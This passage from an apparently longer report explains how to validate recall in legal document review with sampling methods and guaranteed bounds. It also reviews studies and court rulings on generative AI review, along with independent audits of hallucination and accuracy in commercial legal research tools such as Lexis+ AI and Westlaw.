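Webber shows that a plus-or-minus margin of error often wrongly assumes that recall estimates scatter evenly around the true value in a bell curve. In one of his examples, a search has found 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000 in a pool of 100,000, so its true recall is 25%. If an auditor samples 100 retrieved documents and 100 excluded ones, the excluded sample will contain about three relevant documents on average, but sometimes one or none. When it contains none, the estimated recall is 100%. Such overestimates raise the average estimate to 31%.

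The usual formula fails worst when the sample contains no errors. It calculates the uncertainty from the errors in the sample, so in this case it gives a recall of "100%, plus or minus zero". Webber points out that this rewards a party for drawing a small sample, which is less likely to contain a missed document.

He tested nine formulas by simulation. One set of simulated collections mimicked the Legal Track of TREC, a series of American search trials, with half a million to 50 million documents and low richness. The bell-curve formula that practitioners used was supposed to give a range that contained the true recall 95% of the time, but its ranges did so 86% of the time on average. The ranges from a cruder formula, which treats recall as a simple percentage of the relevant documents in the sample, did so 70% of the time.

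He also recalculated results from the trials themselves. In 2009 one team's recall on one search topic was estimated at 78%, with a bell-curve range of 49% to 107%, although recall can't exceed 100%. The same team's result on another topic is more dangerous because its range looks plausible. The estimate was 87%, with a bell-curve range of 83% to 90%, but Webber's preferred method gave a range of 62% to 88%. A court that relied on the bell-curve range would have believed that the team had missed at most 17% of the relevant documents, when it might have missed 38%.

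Webber's preferred method starts with a weak assumption about how many relevant documents each group holds and updates it with the sample. A computer then draws 40,000 plausible pairs of totals, calculates the recall for each pair and discards the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results. In his simulations, the resulting ranges contained the true recall 95% of the time on average.

Accuracy on average may not satisfy an opponent in court, because the method's intervals can contain the true value less often than claimed in some collections if they contain it more often in others. The Clopper-Pearson method's intervals contain the true rate at least as often as claimed in every case, but they are wider. For samples of 20, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 97.7% of the time on average. Webber left guaranteed bounds on recall to later work.

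### What no audit can avoid

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) provide those guaranteed bounds in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. They study any process that selects some items from a collection and discards the rest. Their examples include document review and the retrieval stage of RAG.

They begin by proving that labels from the selected set alone cannot bound how many responsive documents the process missed. Two collections could have identical selected documents, while the excluded documents are all unresponsive in one and all responsive in the other. An auditor who reads only the selected documents, as the searchers did in 1985, sees the same evidence in both and must report the same bound. To hold for the second collection, that bound must allow for every excluded document being responsive, which makes it useless.

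An auditor therefore has to read excluded documents, and the researchers also prove a minimum number. Suppose the pool holds N₀ documents and the auditor wants to rule out m or more misses. Start with a pool that contains no responsive documents, then hide m of them at random. An auditor who reads T documents has at most an m × T ÷ N₀ chance of finding any. An auditor who finds none has seen exactly what the clean pool would have shown and will give the same verdict. To avoid wrongly clearing the second pool, the auditor has to read enough documents to have a good chance of finding one. The average number of labels must be at least:

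(1 − β − δ) × N₀ ÷ m

Here δ is the allowed chance of clearing a pool with m or more misses, and β is the allowed chance of failing to clear a pool with no misses.

If both are 5%, an auditor who wants to rule out 1,000 misses in a pool of a million needs at least 900 labels on average. This minimum holds even if the auditor chooses each document in light of the previous ones or also reads the entire selected set. A simple random sample needs about 3,000 labels, so a better method can save at most about two-thirds of the work.

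The formula also shows why checking recall takes such a large sample when responsive documents are scarce. Suppose a review has found 400 responsive documents and excluded a million others. To show recall of at least 80%, the party has to rule out 100 misses among the excluded documents. That takes a random sample of about 29,500 of them with no responsive documents in it, and no method could do it with fewer than 9,000 on average.

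The minimum number of labels in these theorems applies only to guarantees that hold whatever the software did. Those guarantees cover cases that a party could fairly call absurd, such as the documents ranked last being as likely to be responsive as any others, or even all being responsive. Someone willing to assume that the ranking is roughly right could manage with fewer labels. But the bound would then be only as reliable as that assumption, and the validation is partly meant to check whether the software ranked documents properly. Webber makes the same point about estimation in general, that stronger assumptions give tighter bounds but move the uncertainty into the assumptions.

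### A guaranteed bound on recall

A bound on misses becomes a bound on recall only when the auditor also knows how much the process found. If people have accurately reviewed every selected document, they can count. Otherwise, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari sample both groups, take a cautious figure from each and combine them:

recall ≥ fewest found ÷ (fewest found + most missed)

In their worked example, a filter has selected 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An auditor reads 300 of the 70,000 excluded sentences and finds none relevant, then reads 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, which suggests that the filter found about 6,000 relevant sentences. To be 95% sure of the final answer, the auditor allows a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two estimates. The hypergeometric calculation then shows that the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences and found at least 4,983.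 Recall is therefore at least 4,983 ÷ (4,983 + 853), or 85%.

The simple estimate from the same samples would have been 100%. A single sampled sentence can also change the guaranteed figure noticeably. If one of the 300 excluded sentences had been relevant, the limit on misses would have risen to 1,287 and guaranteed recall would have dropped to 79%, or to 75% if two had been relevant. The method can be extended to three groups, and in the invented *Broiler Chicken* example it turns the 82% estimate into a guarantee of about 74%.

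Sampling the excluded pool directly also takes fewer labels than sampling the whole collection when the aim is to limit misses. In the worked example, a sample from all 100,000 sentences would need 431 labels to match the 300 drawn from the excluded pool, because nearly a third would fall among sentences the filter had selected. If the filter had selected 80% of the collection, sampling the whole collection would take five times as many labels as sampling the excluded pool.

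All these guarantees assume that the assessor labels every item correctly, which is a strong assumption given how often competent reviewers disagree.

### Keep tuning apart from certification

For the guarantees to hold, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also require a party to settle its selection process and audit plan before anyone looks at the audit labels. The party may tune the process as much as it likes beforehand on other documents, but it can't certify the process with labels that helped to build or choose it.

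The practical reason, according to Bat-Leah, is that software learns the peculiarities of its training documents, so it does better on them than on documents it has never processed. Recall measured on the training documents is therefore likely to be too high.

People can break the rule without retraining anything on the audit sample. Suppose a party fails its audit, reads the missed documents, adds a search term that catches them and recalculates recall on the same sample. The new figure will look better even if the term finds nothing else in the collection. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even learning only whether the audit passed or failed gives the party information about where the misses are. The party may use the opened sample to improve its process, but it then needs a fresh one for the next audit.

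Fresh samples don't entirely solve the problem of repeated attempts. A process that should fail has up to a 5% chance of passing each audit by luck, and up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent audits. A party can allow for this by dividing the 5% among the attempts in advance. The researchers calculate that certifying ten versions of a process at once, each with an elusion rate under 1%, takes 528 clean items per version instead of 299.

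Extending a disappointing sample has a similar effect. The sample sizes in the table at the start are valid only if the auditor chooses one beforehand. Suppose an auditor draws 299 documents and, if one of them has an error, continues to 473 in the hope of finding no more. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the chance of passing at either 299 or 473 documents is about 7.6%, not 5%.

### Using a sample to decide when to stop

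Callaghan and Müller-Hansen turned the hypergeometric calculation into a test for when to stop reading. Reviewers first read the papers that the software ranks highest, then at some point switch to drawing papers at random from the unread pool. After each draw, the test calculates the smallest number of relevant papers that the pool must have held for recall to be below the target. It then calculates the probability that the random sample would contain so few relevant papers if the pool had held that many. Reviewers stop if this probability is below 5%.

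One of their collections, which had 47 relevant papers among 5,999, shows how demanding this can be. The software was very good, and reviewers reached the target of 95% recall when they had found 45 relevant papers and still had 5,029 papers unread. But they couldn't know they had reached it without ruling out that three or more relevant papers remained. That would have taken a random sample of about 3,200 of the 5,029, with no relevant papers in it. In another collection, where they had to rule out 13 or more relevant papers among 3,369 unread, a sample of about 690 would have been enough.

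The researchers ran the test 100 times on each of 21 collections. It stopped short of the target in 3.29% of runs, within the 5% they had allowed. A common rule of thumb, to stop after 50 irrelevant papers in a row, fell short in 39% of runs. A third method estimated the number of relevant papers from a random sample at the start and stopped after finding 95% of that number. It fell short in about 40% of runs. The defendants in the chemicals case planned to stop in much the same way at 70%, though they also proposed a check at the end. The researchers' test saved reviewers only 15% of the reading on average, compared with 41% for the rule of thumb.

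That cost is the main practical objection. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticises methods that certify recall for ignoring the cost of certification, and proposes considering both that cost and the goal of the screening. A research team that only wants a stable average from many studies may not need the last few papers. That argument is weaker for a litigant, since one missed email can matter more than a thousand others.

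Many researchers don't report a stopping rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 research reviews that let software exclude papers unread and found that 57 didn't state when or why screening stopped.

The stopping test also has a theoretical gap, because it rechecks the result after every paper, like the auditor who keeps extending a sample, without a formal correction. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge this but consider the effect small, because in a million simulated samples for each of six scenarios, the rate of stopping too early was within 0.2 percentage points of the intended 5%. The simulations are good evidence for collections like those six, but they don't guarantee the same result for every collection. A party that needs a guarantee can fix the sample size in advance and calculate the bound once.

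## Has generative AI already been tested this way in document review?

Lawyers have already applied these samples to language models, but only where the model labels documents. A lawyer writes a prompt that describes what counts as responsive, and the model returns a label for each document. Ahmadia and colleagues describe this as predictive coding with a new classification engine. Reviewers label a control set of documents without seeing the model's labels, and the lawyer rewrites the prompt until the two sets of labels agree well enough. Because the lawyer tuned the prompt on the control set, the final measurement needs a fresh sample.

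### The Redgrave study

The most detailed public test appears in *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, which Robert Keeling and three colleagues at the American law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. They ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. Keeling explains in *Results Are In*, an article on the software vendor Relativity's blog, that they deliberately made the test hard. To be responsive, a document had to contain evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances. Merely mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

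One review used aiR for Review, Relativity's generative tool. The other used Relativity's older active-learning software, which ranked documents for a team of 24 people to read and mark. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without seeing the tool's output, and found that 73 were responsive.

| | Generative tool | Older software with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
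| Responsive documents found | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Elusion rate | About 1% | About 3% |
| Human work | About 18 hours | About 1,123 hours |

The counts in the first row follow from the percentages. The recall intervals are wide because they depend on 73 documents, not 1,000. But they don't overlap, so an unlucky sample probably doesn't explain the gap.

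The human team had also run the usual elusion test on its own work. None of the sampled documents was responsive, so the software reported 100% recall. According to the study, in a passage reprinted by ACEDS, both figures are accurate, because the 64% also takes into account responsive documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The software had also learned from those wrong decisions. Cameron concludes in *Gen AI TAR* that validation has to cover the people and the software together.

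### A sound sample and a misleading comparison

Redgrave gave its data to Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman, who reanalysed it. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026), they argue that the two recall figures measure different tasks. In the older process, a document counted as found only if the software picked it out and a human reviewer then marked it responsive, whereas nobody could overrule the generative tool's selections.

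They therefore calculated recall for both systems under both rules:

| | Human reviewers can reject documents | The software's selection stands |
|---|---|---|
| Generative tool | 59.5% | 88% |
| Older software | 64% | 97.2% |

The published comparison was between the generative tool's 88% and the older software's 64%, but these figures come from different columns. Within each column, the older software did slightly better. The human reviewers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so any process that let them make the final decision would have had a recall of around 65% at best.

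The sample was sound, and so are both original estimates. Their confidence intervals correctly describe how much the estimates might vary with another sample, but the intervals cannot show that one estimate includes human mistakes and the other doesn't.

The reanalysis also has weaknesses. The older software reached 97.2% by selecting 34,409 documents, more than three-quarters of the collection. Selecting that many at random would find 76% of the responsive ones on average. The generative tool reached 88% with about 10,000. Cormack and Grossman concede that using the older software this way would probably cost too much to be proportionate. In the other column, the systems differ by only three or four documents out of 73. That sample is too small to show a modest difference in either direction, so it doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

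A better comparison for the generative tool is a version of continuous active learning that trains on a fixed sample, here 2,000 of the human team's decisions, and then labels the remaining documents. Cormack and Grossman report that it roughly matched the generative tool, and that training and running it took eight seconds on ordinary hardware once the documents had been prepared. They developed this method, so they have an interest in the result, just as Relativity has an interest in publicising the original result.

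Matching the tasks also changes the comparison of working hours. Keeling expects people to review the documents that the tool flags. For 10,000 documents, that review would have taken the same team a few hundred hours on top of the 18 hours. It would also have made 59.5% the relevant recall figure for the generative tool.

### Will the figures hold for other collections?

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, an earlier study of the same tool by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, compared the tool's labels with human reviewers' decisions on 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter. Recall was 89%, similar to that in the opioid study, but precision was 85%, about three times as high.

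Keeling blames the low richness of the opioid documents, and the arithmetic partly supports him. The tool wrongly flagged about 17% of the nonresponsive documents in the sample. At the same error rates, its precision would be about 84% if half the documents in a collection were responsive, but about 5% if only 1% were. Cormack and Grossman reply that predictive coding achieved a precision of 67% to 88% in government-run trials in 2009, on topics with a richness of 0.3% to 1.5%. Low richness makes high precision harder to achieve but doesn't rule it out. The effect of richness also means the tool might do worse on the full archive of 1.4 million documents, since Redgrave's 45,004 were not a random selection from it.

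Cormack and Grossman also note that the study covers one case, one human team and one attempt at writing prompts, and that Redgrave keeps the prompts confidential. They add that the opioid litigation received heavy press coverage, so the result may not apply to disputes that nobody has written about.

### How far do reviewers agree?

Every figure in the study measures agreement with one expert. Cormack and Grossman compare reviewers by their overlap, which is the number of documents both marked responsive divided by the number at least one marked responsive. If two reviewers each mark 100 documents and 75 are the same, they have marked 125 different documents between them, so their overlap is 75 ÷ 125, or 0.6.

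| Decisions compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Original review in a US Justice Department merger inquiry, and two later teams | 0.163 and 0.158 |
| One retired analyst, and two others | 0.295 and 0.350 |
| A state archivist, and the same archivist at another time | 0.602, 0.642 and 0.806 |
| The Redgrave expert, and the human team | 0.322 |
| The Redgrave expert, and the generative tool, counting marginal documents | 0.275 |
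| The Redgrave expert, and the generative tool, without marginal documents | 0.421 |

The archivist has three figures because he sorted documents into three categories.

These overlaps are easier to interpret as recall. If two reviewers mark about the same number of documents, an overlap of 0.350 means that each finds only 52% of the documents the other marks, and an overlap of 0.158 means 27%. Both are well below lawyers' informal benchmark of 70%. Even scoring one set of the archivist's decisions against his other set, with an overlap of 0.602, would give a recall of only about 75%.

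In the last row, the generative tool's stricter labels agreed with the expert better than the human team's did. But the tool reached 88% recall only when marginal documents counted as responsive. Its recall also depends on who wrote the prompt, since a lawyer who happens to read the request as the expert does will get higher recall from the same software than one who reads it differently.

After the blind review, the expert also re-examined 151 documents that he had marked nonresponsive and the tool had marked responsive, this time with the tool's explanations and citations. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved six more to borderline. If those ten count as responsive, the tool found 74 of 83 responsive documents, and its recall rises to 89%.

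A second look at those documents could only improve the tool's score. A fair second look would also have included documents on which the expert and the tool had agreed, since both could have missed the same responsive document. Cameron objects that no second expert checked the changes, so nobody knows whether the expert was right to change his decisions after reading the tool's explanations.

### What courts have required

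In March 2026, a mock judge at Legalweek, a legal technology conference, found generative review defensible based on its recall and precision. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, noted that no real court had yet given an opinion on it. A real court gave one in June 2026 but didn't ask for recall or precision figures.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising its market. LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 search strings, then let aiR make the final decisions about responsiveness while people checked samples from each category. The subscribers asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people doing the checking. Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, denied the request. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) explains that she treated the tool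 as a form of technology-assisted review. The parties' existing agreement required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using such technology. To get more, the subscribers had to show a specific deficiency in the production, but they had pointed only to the number of documents under review, 204,444.

Beeler also allowed the search strings. The subscribers had not shown that any string was too narrow, and without the strings LinkedIn would have had to run several terabytes of files through the tool.

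The ruling is weak evidence that generative review works. Neither side disputed that software could make the final decisions, so Beeler didn't have to rule on that. Nobody outside LinkedIn learned what its samples showed. The ruling also leaves the subscribers with the familiar problem of showing a deficiency in documents they cannot see. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that the order binds no other court.

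About a week later, another magistrate judge in the same district, Robert Illman, signed a far more demanding protocol in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a copyright case that authors had brought against an AI company. He didn't impose it, because the two sides had negotiated it themselves. Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, goes through its terms. A party that uses AI to decide what to produce must:

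- identify each model and its version, and explain how it chose the documents the model reviewed;
- disclose every prompt, and any change to one within three business days, though it may withhold a proprietary prompt if it lets the other side's lawyers inspect it;
- have people confirm every decision to withhold a document as privileged, and check for hallucination, oversummarisation and misclassification;
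- sample the documents that the AI excluded, at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points;
- report richness, recall, precision and elusion, and negotiate a remedy with the other side if elusion exceeds 3%.

If a party combines keywords with AI, it must also say so in advance and let the other side sample the documents this excludes. That goes further than the *Broiler Chicken* order.

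The 3% limit may be too lenient, though Twigger, a discovery lawyer, calls it "pretty aggressive". In the Redgrave study, the older process missed 26 of the 73 responsive documents in the sample. Those 26 were among 880 excluded documents, so the elusion rate was just under 3%. The process would have met the limit despite missing more than a third of the responsive documents. The protocol also requires reporting recall, which matters more, but the duty to negotiate a remedy depends on elusion.

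ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the two cases and advises lawyers to negotiate for these figures at the start, because a court might not order them later. The advice is sensible, although one contested order doesn't establish a trend. Two days after Beeler's ruling, another judge in the district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked nonresponsive. That review used conventional predictive coding. Berman and colleagues expect courts to keep reaching different conclusions when the parties have no agreement.

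Professional bodies have so far offered methods and discussion papers more than firm requirements. In 2024 the journal of the Sedona Conference, which publishes guidance for lawyers and judges, carried a model that fits generative tools into the older two-stage process of training and testing. In April 2026 one of the Conference's working groups was still looking for gaps in the existing guidance, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Generative AI in Discovery* (2026). EDRM, an e-discovery organisation, published a testing framework in Emory's *Practical Testing for Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI Review* (2025), but labelled it as her own opinion. The Law Society Gazette reports that in England the legal technology association ILTA has issued guidance, and a group reviewing the disclosure rules is considering a best-practice guide.

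### Why a label is easier to check than an answer

The Redgrave collection was fixed, as in any document review, so every document that either process missed had a known chance of entering the expert's sample. The expert also judged every sampled document by one definition of responsiveness, but each question asked of a research tool needs its own standard for what a good answer contains.

A label is also easy to check blind, because the expert could read a document and decide without seeing what the tool had concluded. Someone who grades a written answer has to read it, and may find it persuasive. The expert reconsidered 16 of 151 decisions after he read the tool's explanations.

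Practitioners already apply existing validation methods when generative AI classifies documents, but rely on standards of professional responsibility when it interprets them, according to an article summarised in Morgan Lewis' *Ground Truth* (2026). Cameron notes that the Redgrave study did not test summaries, chronologies or case narratives, though the same software can produce them, and that a chronology has no yes-or-no answer key.

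The explanations that aiR attaches to its labels are closer to what a legal research tool produces, since they make claims about a document and cite passages from it. The study's recall and precision figures don't cover these explanations, so a correct label counted as a success even if the document didn't support the reason given for it.

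## What have audits of commercial legal AI found?

Few people outside the vendors have tested the answers that commercial legal research tools generate. The newest such audit, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested two tools on yes-or-no questions about state law. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%. Two earlier audits used open questions. One reported hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, and the other gave every AI product an accuracy score of about 80%. These figures measure different things, and none comes from a random sample of the questions lawyers ask.

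### The 2024 study of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues, who drew up the definition of hallucination given earlier, ran their audit between March and May 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. They put 202 queries to three products:

- 80 were general research questions, such as bar exam questions and questions about what a case decided.
- 70 depended on the place or the date, such as questions on which federal appeals courts disagree.
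- 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

The researchers took 40 queries word for word from existing question sets and wrote or adapted the other 162. They registered the whole list before running it, so they couldn't later drop queries the tools handled well. They pasted each query into the tools by hand and graded the answers themselves. Another grader, who had only the written criteria, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

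| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | About 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

Accurate answers were both correct and grounded, and incomplete ones were refusals or ungrounded.

Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it often gave no usable answer. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers and has no direct access to cases or statutes. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about 44% for Westlaw's tool and about 21% for Lexis+ AI.

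Some errors reversed what a real case had decided. Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood*, a 1968 California decision, as finding that a ban on running a grocery store in a building was potentially unenforceable, but the court had overturned a lower court's finding that the ban was unenforceable. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made it a crime to sleep on state land without permission and cited *Byrd v. State*, in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down.

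The researchers compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved, which suggested where the errors arose. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant.

If the 202 queries were a random sample, the Clopper-Pearson method would give these 95% intervals:

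| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 58% to 71% | 12% to 23% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 35% to 49% | 27% to 40% |

The intervals for the two tools don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. But the intervals account only for chance in drawing questions, and the researchers didn't draw theirs at random. They chose queries that were challenging and covered the situations in which lawyers most need research. They state that their hallucination rate is not meant as an unbiased estimate for all legal queries, and that only the vendors know what users really ask. The mix of queries affects the rate, because the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions and less accurate on the kinds that lawyers ask in practice.

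How the questions were picked hardly matters for the researchers' own purpose, which was to find out whether RAG had solved hallucination, as vendors had suggested. A Thomson Reuters executive had said in February 2024 that RAG reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Dozens of hallucinations on ordinary legal topics are enough to refute that, but a law firm can't tell from them how often its own lawyers will encounter one.

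### How the vendors replied

Thomson Reuters had not made Westlaw's AI tool generally available for academic research, and the first version of the Stanford study tested Ask Practical Law AI. The company objected that this was the wrong product for testing legal research. Shortly after the report came out, it agreed to give the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). In the retest, the Westlaw tool hallucinated 33% of the time, nearly twice the rate for Lexis+ AI.

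According to TaxProf Blog, Mike Dahn, who ran product management at Westlaw, then thanked the researchers and offered to work with them on benchmarks, but the company maintained that its internal tests showed lower rates of hallucination. It may well be right, since a vendor knows what its customers ask, and everyday questions are probably easier than the ones in the study. But a customer can't judge an internal rate without knowing how the company chose the questions and who graded the answers.

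According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, LexisNexis eventually moved from advertising "hallucination-free" results to promising fewer hallucinations, for example when it introduced its assistant Protégé in January 2025. At least one American lawyer quoted the older claim to a court to explain relying on Lexis+ AI, and was later fined $3,500.

The companies have since replaced the products in the study. *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, a guide by James Ju on Thomson Reuters's site, compares the current products, CoCounsel Legal and Lexis+ with Protégé. In *Lexis AI vs Westlaw AI*, Vaquill AI reports finding no independent retest commissioned by either company and concludes that the 2024 figures remain the most credible available. Vaquill sells a rival product, and its conclusion goes too far, because the figures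 are credible only for the software lawyers used in the spring of 2024. Magesh and colleagues noticed the answers changing even while they were testing, particularly those from Lexis+ AI.

### The Vals reports

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published its first report on legal tools in February 2025. It compared four products (Harvey, Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver) with lawyers who worked without generative AI. The seven tasks included summarising documents, marking up contracts and building chronologies. The AI tools outperformed the lawyers on four of the seven, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025). In most of these tasks the tool works on documents it is given, so the scores are little evidence of whether it can find the right law.

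Vals AI moved legal research into a separate study, *VLAIR* (2025), which it published in October. The study tested three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with ChatGPT. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss contributed 200 questions on American law, each with a model answer and the sources an answer should cite. Vals collected the answers in July 2025, sending each question to each product at least three times to reduce random variation. It then removed anything that would identify the product. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer blind, and a third checked every score of zero.

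LawNext reports accuracy scores of 81% for Counsel Stack, 80% each for Alexi and ChatGPT, and 79% for Midpage, though the lowest figure in Vals AI's own summary is 78%. Lawyers from one American firm, who could use any research tool except generative AI, scored 71%. *Alexi* (2025), Vals AI's page on that product's results, gives the same figure for the lawyers.

An accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers were wrong, because graders gave partial marks:

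- 3 points for an answer with no misinterpretations or factual errors and at most minor omissions;
- 2 for a right conclusion with small errors or omissions;
- 1 for a right conclusion with errors or omissions serious enough to cast doubt on the whole answer;
- 0 for a wrong answer or none.

If one grader scores 100 answers out of three points each, the overall score is 80% whether 80 answers earn full marks and 20 earn nothing, or 40 earn full marks and 60 earn two points. If each of those 60 answers lost a point for a small factual error, Magesh and colleagues would count all 60 as hallucinations, since their definition covers any false statement. If each lost the point for leaving something out, the researchers would count none. An accuracy score of 80% is therefore compatible with any hallucination rate from zero to 60%, not counting problems with the citations.

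Vals graded citations separately, as "authoritativeness". The three legal products averaged 76% on it and ChatGPT scored 70%. The overall score is 50% accuracy, 40% authoritativeness, and 10% clarity and presentation, so an answer that is wrong in substance could in principle earn half the marks. Overall, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

Averages also don't show how often an answer scored zero. The lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products, even though their average was lower. Vals attributes the lower average partly to the lawyers' short answers, which often earned only partial marks because they left out elements of the model answer. A firm might reasonably prefer the lawyers' results if it worries about wrong or missing answers, or the software's if it wants a thorough first draft.

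Another comparison in the report should be read with caution. Vals states that the AI products' average score beat the lawyers' on 150 questions, by a mean of 31 percentage points, and that the lawyers led by only 9 points where they did better. Those figures imply that the AI products led by about 21 points overall, but the reported lead is about 7.

The binomial formula is meant for yes-or-no results, but it gives a rough worst-case interval for these averages, because partial marks averaging 80% never vary more than passes and fails with the same average. For 160 passes in 200 questions, the 95% interval is 74% to 85%. The differences of one or two points between the AI products are therefore too small to rank them. The nine-point gap between AI and lawyers is harder to attribute to chance in which questions were chosen, although another firm's lawyers might have scored differently.

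The questions are also closer to practice than those in the 2024 study, since law firms chose them as typical of their work, but they are not a random sample from a record of what lawyers had asked. Vals told each product where to look, with instructions such as "Search California primary law". It acknowledges that this may not have fully tested the products' ability to find sources. It also discloses that at least one of the vendors is its customer.

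### Vendors that chose not to appear

None of the three largest AI legal research platforms appears in the October results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, according to LawNext. vLex did, but withdrew Vincent AI before publication and said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) also reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published.

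The first study had lost a vendor too. LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study* listed five vendors at the outset, including LexisNexis, but only four appeared in the report. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade to Lexis+ AI had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate" (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). An upgrade does make an old score less useful, but vendors upgrade these products constantly, so a company that disliked its score could always give the same reason.

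Vals lets vendors withdraw. It tests a product only with the vendor's explicit approval and on tasks the product was designed for, and it keeps the questions secret from vendors. Letting vendors approve tests and withdraw is defensible because they control access to their products. Their cooperation also lets the evaluator set the product up properly and run hundreds of questions through a direct software connection. A study that excluded every vendor that wanted a veto might have had no products to test.

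When vendors withdraw, the published scores no longer represent all the products that were tested. Suppose ten products each have a true accuracy of 75%. On 200 yes-or-no questions, their scores would typically miss that figure by about three points. If every vendor that scored below 75% withdrew, the remaining scores would average about 77%. This small distortion comes from luck alone, and it grows when the products really differ. If five are right 80% of the time and five only 60%, and the weaker five withdraw, the published average will be 80% when the true average for all ten is 70%.

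A buyer can still learn something about Alexi from its score, but nothing about CoCounsel Legal or Protégé. Readers can't infer from those products' absence that they did badly, because a company may stay out for other reasons. Alexi's marketing encourages that inference anyway: "In a year when many chose not to be tested, Alexi did and excelled."

The *Broiler Chicken* order set a better rule for document review by requiring a party to disclose its results whether they were good or bad. An evaluator could adopt that rule by asking vendors to commit to publication before they see their scores, or could at least name any vendors that withdrew after seeing them.

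### The newest audit of Westlaw and Lexis

Every participant in the October study struggled with the only question that required a 50-state survey. Vals suggested that a workflow designed for such surveys should do much better. Afane and colleagues tested two products sold for this purpose, AI Jurisdictional Surveys on Westlaw and the survey function of Protégé in Lexis+ AI.

Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months each year compiling a 200-page comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. The researchers turned parts of it into 1,647 questions of 40 types. Each asked whether a particular state has a particular rule, such as one that lets people keep receiving benefits while they start a business. The researchers also tested STARA, a statutory research system that some of them had helped to build.

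Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so precision and recall could be reported as in a document review, with a "yes" answer treated like a selected document.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools had similar accuracy but made different kinds of errors. Westlaw's tool found most of the rules on the list, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI's "yes" answers were right more often, but it missed 71% of the rules.

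One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool gave 21 "yes" answers that contradicted the official list, and the researchers confirmed that 20 of them were wrong. In some of those, the tool treated a law on deducting child support as if it covered food stamps.

The accuracy figures look worse next to simple baselines. According to the article, a system that always answered "yes" would have been right on half the questions. The article's error counts suggest that "no" was correct somewhat more often than "yes", so always answering "no" might have done about as well as Westlaw's tool. Standard RAG built from general-purpose models scored 66% to 70% in earlier work on the same benchmark.

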